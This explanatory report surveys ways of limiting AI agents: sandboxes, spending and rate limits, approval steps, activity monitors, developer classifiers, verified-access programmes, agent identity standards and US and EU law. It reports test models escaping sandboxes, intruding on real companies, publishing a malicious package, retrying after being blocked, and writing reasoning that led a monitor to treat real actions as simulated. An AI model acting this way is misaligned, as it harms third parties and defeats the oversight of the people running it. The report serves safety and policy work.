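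The August guidance therefore asks testers to check the sandbox before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test. Finally, it asks them to confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way to escape the sandbox.

Anthropic later gave its models simulated software jobs that they couldn't finish without crossing a sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. None of these jobs was a hacking exercise, so the problem also occurs outside security tests. But models may behave differently when they suspect that a boundary is simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about treating the models' ranking in such tests as exact.

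To be useful to most users, an agent needs access to some outside sites or software. An office worker's agent, for example, can't book a meeting room from inside a sealed environment. Its owner can limit it to the calendar and the booking page, but it can still make mistakes on those two sites.

### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can use, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given time. The Mythos 5 incident shows that a spending limit may achieve little by itself. The model had no money and was trying to get a phone number to register an account. After failing to get money in several ways, it found a free alternative.

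A rate limit could have made more difference to the research model. The longest run lasted 34 hours, so the model must have averaged at least about 265 targets an hour to scan 9,000. A cap of 20 new addresses an hour would have limited it to at most 680, and an alert when it reached the cap might have prompted someone to check. The model might still have found a vulnerable company among those 680.

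Neither limit would have stopped the police tip, because it was free and took one submission. These limits work best against harm that grows with repetition, such as an agent sending the wrong invoice to every customer.

### Approving every step or only some

A person reviewing Mythos 5's upload beforehand could have rejected it and kept the package off PyPI. But these tests ran unattended for many hours, and a person checking each step would also have had to approve thousands of harmless commands.

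Supporters of frequent approval requests argue that they are one of the few safeguards that work before harm happens. Critics object that people start approving out of habit, and Claude Code users' acceptance of nearly all requests suggests that they do. Asking less often saves time and may make people read each request more carefully, but any action the agent doesn't ask about goes ahead unchecked.

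Suppose the invoice firm's agent makes 400 tool calls a day, ten of which write off a debt or move money. Approving every call at 15 seconds each would take 100 minutes. Reviewing only those ten, for a minute each, would take ten minutes and allow a much better check. This seems the better policy for most lawful work, provided the software can identify those ten. That is harder on the open web, where an agent submits a murder tip and a catalogue search the same way, through a form.

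Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code's actions, is one way to decide which actions to block. Anthropic applied it to the records of three of the intrusions and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block hacking that is part of an exercise. An automated check can therefore make the same mistake as the agent about whether an action is authorised.

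When auto mode denies three actions in a row, it prompts the user for instructions. In limited reruns, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a denial and was denied again. Anthropic thinks the attack would have been unlikely to continue without the user finding out.

### When agents ask first

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask. Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 shows the commercial pressure against asking. The company made two versions, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when something legitimately blocked the way. The other was trained without those tasks and was penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. This second version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake, though its account doesn't separate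 the effect of omitting them from the effect of the penalty on questions.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well ten models judge when to ask the user before acting. It has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Each model received every scenario five times. Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios.

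The scenarios in each of 48 pairs were meant to differ in only one feature. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a picture to the trash or deletes it permanently. Models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, and 78 to 100 points less often when the user hadn't asked for it. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is a concern for agents that send emails or publish posts.

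GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% of the cases where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20% and 29%. But a model that acts less rashly doesn't always interrupt more. Gemini 3.6 Flash made fewer mistakes of both kinds than GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model.

High agreement with the students' labels can be misleading, because it can come from recognising alarming words. Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on risky words, and it matched the labels more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% for the models.

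Every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools, than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model was shown a proposed action, so the reason for the drop is unclear. But a company that tests an agent by asking what it would do is likely to overestimate how often the agent will check with the user.

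Models did much better with explicit rules. Three models given written policies scored between 97% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. This supports writing down which actions need approval. But it doesn't show that a model will follow a rule that makes its task impossible, and Anthropic's models tended to work around restrictions in that situation.

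The wording of the agent's question also affects whether it acts after getting approval. When the researchers replied with a plain "yes", the agent went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. It went ahead after only a third of its questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question such as "now or tomorrow?"

These are small, artificial scenarios, and the students often disagreed with one another. Pochampally describes a larger benchmark, AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and those that asked first overstepped less often. Agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping.

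### Activity logs

Anthropic had logs of all four intrusions, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. The January intrusion still went unnoticed for about seven months because, for evaluations like these, the company had generally run automated reviews only after the fact and on a sample of records. The logs made it possible to work out what had happened and whom to notify, but they did not prevent any of the intrusions.

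Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but an agent's own reasoning may mislead them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss harm. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. Running one check with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases but produce more false alarms. Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks, and more false alarms could make such mistakes more likely.

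### Stopping and undoing

Since the intrusions, Anthropic has added a live monitor to its tests. If a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. However, it built them after studying the incidents, so new kinds of overstepping will be a harder test.

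An agent may also need a way to stop itself. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task once it found it couldn't reach its target, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. It had no way to do so and went on to attack real systems. A command that ended the run and reported the problem might have prevented the intrusion with very little effort.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. The security company can replace its stolen passwords, and a company with backups can restore deleted records, but nobody can be sure of recovering copied data. Undoing the damage also depends on a log detailed enough to show what the agent did.

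### When the user intends the harm

Most of these limits protect an honest user from an agent's mistakes but do little against someone who uses an agent to do harm. That person chooses the permissions, approves the steps, can delete the logs and does not want to press the stop button. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had built their own scaffolding, and people approved the main steps as part of the attack.

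A spending limit does not stop someone using a stolen access key, because the key's owner pays. Criminals will not put their own agents in a sandbox, except to practise. An agent that asks before acting may even help them avoid mistakes.

Limits are more useful against misuse when someone other than the attacker controls them. A developer can restrict how fast an account uses its models, but not if the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computers. The target can restrict what each of its accounts may open, so that one stolen password exposes less. PyPI didn't need the agent's cooperation to remove Mythos 5's package, and the checks it used could also have caught a criminal's package.

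## Developers' checks on who uses an agent and for what

A criminal who uses a commercial model has to send requests to the developer's computers or to a company that hosts the model. The developer can therefore check a request before the model answers it, search stored records later, or decline to serve the customer. These checks add to the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

| Check | What it examines | When it acts | Who bears the burden |
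|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Single requests and answers | Before the user gets an answer | People whose lawful work resembles an attack |
| Investigation and ban | An account's activity and its links to other accounts | Usually after some misuse | Customers wrongly flagged, or whose accounts thieves used |
| Data retention | Stored prompts and answers | During later searches | Customers with confidential work |
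| Verification | Identity, employer and type of work | Before the developer relaxes its blocks | Small firms, newcomers and people in excluded regions |
| Limited release | Which organisations most need the model for defence | Before the public gets the model | Everyone left out, including other defenders |
| Sharing findings | Evidence from one company's investigation | After the company detects something | People whose data the company passes on |

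### Classifiers on requests

By June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had classifiers that blocked requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft, according to Guru and colleagues. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", though programmers can still use them to review code and fix known flaws. OpenAI may block a risky request, slow it down or pass it to a different model.

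Classifiers are better at recognising a dangerous subject than a dangerous purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. But it mostly allowed two researchers' work on venoms and toxins, although that work could lead to poisons as well as painkillers. Anthropic intended this, because it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. It concluded that a classifier alone can't allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that the company also needs to know who is asking.

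### Investigations, bans and stored records

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic used automated checks and its own investigators to find the 832 banned accounts in its 2026 study, then updated its classifiers based on patterns in the accounts' activity. A ban may therefore help block later attackers, even though it may come too late to protect people the banned user has already harmed.

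Investigators need records to search. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and hid its traffic by using a "zero data retention" service, which doesn't store what users write. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

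Alibaba's staff similarly moved to a second set of accounts after Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 fraudulent ones they had used to copy Claude's abilities. The number of accounts a company bans is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse it prevents. Anthropic now tries to identify suspicious accounts run by the same organisation and act against them together. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it.

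### Verification for security work

Anthropic relaxes the blocks for people who can show that they do security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, in force since October 2026.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
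| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. Red teams must also provide evidence of their work and confirmation that somebody with authority over the target approves each test. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest level. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden at every level, and safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, stay in place.

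OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Its lower level, Blue, relaxes refusals on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users need the higher level, Red, for relaxed refusals on GPT-6 Astra. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check and use a physical security key, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get into the account.

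OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Verification establishes who somebody is, but a skilled person who passes may still have bad intentions. One of the students behind the Hunan hacking operation had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. Identity checks can also be defeated. A Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's September report tricked people into completing genuine identity checks on other services, then took over their verified sessions. Even so, an attacker whose real name is on file is easier to prosecute than one with an anonymous account. The most direct evidence on these programmes would be a count of approved users who later lost access for misuse.

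### Project Glasswing and sharing what it finds

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations it selected access to the withheld Mythos Preview, beginning with about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

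These results show that the model was useful to defenders, but by May people could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company began offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect critical infrastructure.

The original terms also restricted what partners could tell outsiders. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic changed the policy in May. Partners can now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. They must follow responsible disclosure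 norms, which usually means giving a program's maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

Developers also share findings about misuse with other companies. After banning the studio behind the fake dating apps, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their store reviews. Anthropic could only cut off the studio's access to Claude, but Apple and Google could remove the apps from their stores. Anthropic also alerted other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

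### Why so little misuse of Fable and Mythos?

Anthropic's September report found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models except in one case of illicit copying, the use of a model's answers to train another model without permission. That case apparently involved Fable, which is open to the public, since Anthropic had seen no copying attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

That case is also some of the best evidence that the safeguards had an effect. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking ability but gave up after its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those had weaker safeguards. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic attributes to the blocks on its stronger ones. Anthropic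 estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In both cases the safeguards led users to switch to another model. This limits harm if the other model is much less capable, as it was in the bird flu case, but less so if a competitor offers a model that is nearly as good.

Small numbers of users could also explain the finding. Only vetted organisations had access to Mythos, and the US government directive on foreign nationals kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off for part of the eight months the report covers. If these models handled 2% of Claude's traffic and misuse was spread in proportion to traffic, there would be a 55% chance (0.98^30) that none of 30 misuse cases involved them, even if their safeguards were no better than those on other models. If they handled 20%, the chance would be about 0.1%. Publishing their actual share of traffic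 would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Some misuse may have gone undetected. Some customers are exempt from data retention, so investigators have less data to search, and someone using a stolen key looks like its owner. Anthropic noticed one group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This shows that Anthropic can detect a persistent group, but it doesn't show how many less conspicuous groups it missed.

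The finding is therefore moderate evidence that the strongest models are harder to misuse, and weak evidence about how much harm the safeguards prevent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi, is more confident and thinks safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones. That view is hard to reconcile with the thefts and surveillance in the September report, which involved models that Anthropic was already monitoring. A better test of the safeguards would compare the rate of misuse on the same model before and after the developer strengthened a classifier.

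### The pause on new releases

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In November 2026, Anthropic judged its own misuse classifiers inadequate for its next models. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

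This is consistent with the September report, since a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. But the statement gives no error rate or target, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or when the pause should end. It also covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give vetted organisations a new model earlier, as it did with Mythos Preview.

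The pause is separate from Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted that time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Protecting the weights also matters for preventing misuse, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's checks.

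### Stolen and resold access

Criminals value a verified customer's key because it comes with the customer's good reputation. Anthropic describes a market in which thieves collect keys and login sessions, brokers sell them, and resellers use each one until it stops working. One reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning that account would cut them all off without revealing who they were.

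Some buyers become victims themselves. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Developers have responded with stricter login rules. Anthropic's verification programme requires organisations to replace access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys even at its lowest level. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have cut to a week at most. The limit does not apply to ordinary customers outside the programme. It is also less effective against malware on a customer's computer, which can steal each new login as the customer creates it. The two higher levels therefore require organisations to use computers they control, and the highest also requires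 malware protection.

### Switching to another model

The platform behind the chikungunya application changed its software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Before each release, a test checked that requests Claude would normally refuse went to one of those models. Claude wrote much of this software because the developer had described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

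Sharing findings is the main response to this problem, because another company can then look for the same people on its own service. This works only if that company investigates and has its own safeguards. A company that loses customers to a more permissive competitor also has a commercial reason to relax its checks, which is one argument for common rules.

None of these checks covers an open-weight model that an attacker runs on their own computers. Such models can become more capable by copying a stronger model, which means training on its answers. Anthropic's research found that this can give a model dangerous abilities even if few of the answers concern dangerous subjects. A model that copies Claude this way doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used copied material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Alibaba has released earlier Qwen models as open weights.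 Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but the safety concern could still be valid.

Restricted release can still give defenders a head start before open-weight models catch up, though Glasswing's backlog of repairs limits the benefit. Companies that host open-weight models could also run their own classifiers, which would cover users who lack the equipment to run a large model.

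### Defenders who get blocked

A false alarm can do harm if it blocks someone responding to an attack. A hospital that applies for Defense Access only after a break-in has begun may wait two days for a decision while the attacker continues. The delay is less serious for organisations that apply in advance, and Anthropic lets qualified applicants for the higher levels use a lower level while they wait.

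The rules are hardest on people without an established employer. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if she is better at finding flaws than many companies. A testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers. It then needs separate approval to work for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not use the model. These requirements make it harder to get access through a fake security company, but they also favour established firms over honest new ones.

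Both companies warn that verified users may still be blocked from permitted work. OpenAI also removed some people's Blue access because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get it back. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so law-abiding defenders there have to do without it, though attackers can buy stolen access.

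### Monitoring and privacy

According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's verified access programme accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. The programme requires data retention by default, and people at Anthropic may review requests that its automated checks flag.

A developer's records of requests are awkward for a security firm, whose requests may describe weaknesses that its clients haven't repaired yet. A thief who reached those records would have a list of ways into the clients' systems. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems showed that developers are targets too.

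Stored requests can also expose people who never chose to use the developer's service. Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One set came from an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry, and included working passwords for a government database. Anthropic argues that developers can now see threats that even governments can't, and that sharing what they learn helps with defence. The same access could let a company, or a government pressuring it, learn the secrets of people who have done nothing wrong.

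Developers can reduce this drawback without giving up monitoring. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention, and plans a system that will let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. That would better protect a client's secrets, but investigators might find it harder to connect one customer's activity with another's. This would matter most when investigating large operations that spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

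## Rules outside the developer: agent identity, website terms, standards and law

A developer can check only what happens on its own service. A shop, bank or forum often can't tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent, which company made the agent, or who sent it. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed ways for agents to identify themselves, and US courts have begun to consider what a website can do about an agent that doesn't.

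### Telling agents apart

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent IDs to car number plates, which let the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. Similarly, a court or trusted intermediary could connect an agent's ID to a person or company. Each running copy of an agent would have its own ID, because two people's copies can behave differently. The ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators if someone split a harmful job among them.

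Some companies already use a simpler form that shows only whose agent is making a request. Browsers and other programs have long identified themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can copy another's. To sign requests, an agent's operator publishes one digital key and keeps a matching one secret. The agent attaches a signature that only the secret key can produce, and the website checks it against the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Visa announced a similar system for shopping agents that October.

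A valid signature doesn't show who the user is or whether the user approved a purchase. For example, ChatGPT's agent uses the same company signature for a fraudster as for any other user.

### One delegation, from buyer to shop

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that show on whose behalf an agent acts. The credentials build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another, or give a calendar program access to their airline bookings.

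1. **Login.** The manager logs in to an identity provider, such as Google. The provider issues a token, a signed digital record of who she is.
2. **Registration.** She registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's developer does so automatically. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
3. **Delegation.** She signs a third token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do: buy toner from one supplier, for up to $500, by Friday.
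4. **Request.** The agent sends the supplier's shop an order with these credentials.
5. **Check.** The shop verifies the tokens, makes sure that the permission hasn't expired and that the manager hasn't withdrawn it, and compares the order with the limits.
6. **Decision.** The shop accepts an order for $420 or rejects one for $620, and records what happened.

The shop's ordinary software makes the check, so it works even if a hijacker controls the agent. But it covers only the limits the manager set. A hijacker could still have $500 worth of toner sent to his own address unless she had also fixed the delivery address. The protection also depends on the shop enforcing the limits, which South and colleagues acknowledge could be a point of failure.

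Most people won't write formal permissions. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's plain-language instructions into precise rules, which the user then approves. The user may miss a mistake in the translation, and an attacker may try to influence it. Precise rules work better for files and accounts than for open-ended tasks, since "may open this folder" is easier to enforce than "may sort out the supplier problem".

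An agent may pass part of the job to another agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would let an agent pass on some or all of its own permissions but no others. For instance, the toner agent could let a price-comparison agent view the supplier's prices but couldn't let it spend $800.

Current login standards don't fit agents well, according to *AI Identity* (2026). OAuth is designed for a person who is present to consent and a program that then contacts one service, but an agent may act hours later and contact several. Without changes, the agent either reuses the user's token, which makes its actions look like the user's, or gets a permanent key that grants too much access. Newer methods solve parts of this problem. One exchanges the user's token for a new token showing that the agent is acting on the user's behalf. Another lets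 the user approve a request on a different device from the one where it began.

### Payment rules

South and colleagues advise having the booking service store the card securely and enforce a spending limit, instead of putting the card number in the agent's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds signed evidence of what the buyer agreed to. A buyer who is present signs the final basket, while a buyer who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as the product and the maximum price.

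This evidence helps in a dispute but doesn't settle who pays. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but not if the person using the card had "apparent authority". Under this doctrine, a person can be responsible for what her agent appeared to have permission to do, even if she never gave that permission. Courts developed the doctrine for human agents, and South and colleagues say it is still uncertain how it will apply to AI. A signed spending limit would make such disputes easier to resolve, because a shop that accepted a $620 order against a $500 limit could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have permission.

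Another US law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, can release a person from a mistake she made while dealing with an automated system that gave her no way to correct it. This could help a customer who mistypes an order to a shop's agent, but it is less clear whether it would help a buyer whose own agent ordered the wrong thing.

### Objections to agent identity

Identifying agents could let companies track people across the internet. An identity provider that handles every login can see which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym, or using credentials that reveal only the fact a service needs, but both add complexity. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked activity records would show attackers which agents are worth hijacking.

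It could also give large firms more control. If websites accept agents only from a few well-known companies, an individual running her own agent may be unable to use it there. Shops could also use the labels that identify dangerous agents to block competitors' agents.

Quality certificates for agents might not be reliable either. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found websites with TRUSTe privacy certificates were significantly less trustworthy than websites without them. Untrustworthy firms had the most to gain from a certificate, and TRUSTe often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to.

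The most serious objection to relying on agent identification to prevent misuse is that criminals won't identify their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding identification, for example by giving identified agents a separate, faster entrance with higher limits. A website could then treat unidentified automated traffic with more suspicion. But it would first have to recognise that the traffic is automated, and the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs are unreliable. Criminals can also steal an honest user's credentials, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

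Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, showed both the need for identification and its risks. More than 1.5 million agent accounts appeared within days, and Csernatoni and Pawlak report that 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly ninety each. Linking accounts to people would have revealed this. But a badly configured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, so a system that links agents to people would need much better protection.

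### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are in court over whether the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser may access a website even if the owner forbids it. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its agent to shop on Amazon, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer-crime law, and California's equivalent law. Perplexity replied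 that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused her order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

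On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission. The judges decided that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the agent is only "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

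The court limited its decision to these facts and this kind of claim. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

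Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if the statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, because the ruling assumed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

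Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

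For now, a developer whose agent works through the user's own browser has some protection from computer-crime claims, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers. The website can still block the agent, and the user may be breaking a contract. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, sees problems either way. If websites can enforce every ban, people may have to check each site's terms before using an agent. If they can't, site owners lose a power they need against hostile traffic, though they also tend to overuse it.

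### Computer crime and fraud

The court's reasoning makes it easier to hold a criminal responsible, because someone who sends an agent into a hospital's network can't easily blame the agent if the law treats it as his tool. US wire-fraud law covers anyone who uses electronic messages in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property, even if an agent writes the messages.

Hijacking an agent is probably also a crime, even if the hijacker never connects to the victim's computer directly. California's statute covers anyone who causes unauthorised access, as well as anyone who gains it directly.

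Overstepping is harder to fit into computer-crime law. During the 2026 safety tests, an agent entered real companies' systems, apparently without anyone intending it to. If the agent isn't a person and no person meant to break in, there may be no offence under a law that requires intent. The companies could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

A firm that deploys an agent can be responsible for what the agent tells customers. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, but it lost because the chatbot was part of its service. South and colleagues take this as a sign that companies may also be liable for their agents' actions.

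### Official guidance on rogue agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which makes ten recommendations on handling agents that exceed their instructions. The document uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI". Its recommendations cover technical limits, monitoring, evidence, shutting an agent down, testing its containment before restarting it, and telling affected parties, the government and the public.

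*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the agencies' advice on handling "rogue" agents. The agencies count an incident only if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent's action. The advice therefore covers the intrusions during safety tests, but not the 2025 espionage campaign or a hijacked mailbox. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

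All ten recommendations are voluntary. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that they leave victims exposed. They include coordinating with affected parties, but they don't give a company the right to be told when an agent has entered its systems. That right would matter because the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

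Other official work also covers deliberate misuse. In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incidents caused by attacks, misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. CISA's guidance for organisations under attack calls for faster containment of intrusions by agents, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). Defenders can follow that advice without knowing who sent the agent.

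### What the AI laws cover

The newer AI laws mostly place duties on developers, as the table shows.

| Rule | Person misusing an agent | Firm deploying an agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Yes, for intentional unauthorised access | If it directs the access | Probably not just for supplying the agent |
| Fraud law | Yes | If it takes part in the deception | If it knowingly helps |
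| US agencies' ten practices | No | Possibly, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not, apart from banned uses | Yes, mainly for high-risk uses | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Large developers of the most advanced models |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Deployers' duties depend on what the agent does. A bank that uses an agent to judge people's creditworthiness will have to keep the agent's logs and assign someone to oversee it, but a company that uses an agent to buy toner will not. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit decisions until December 2027.

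The Act also requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The Chinese studio's dating apps would probably have broken this rule in the EU. The rule might not have deterred a studio willing to deceive thousands of users, but it would give a regulator grounds to act without proving that anyone lost money.

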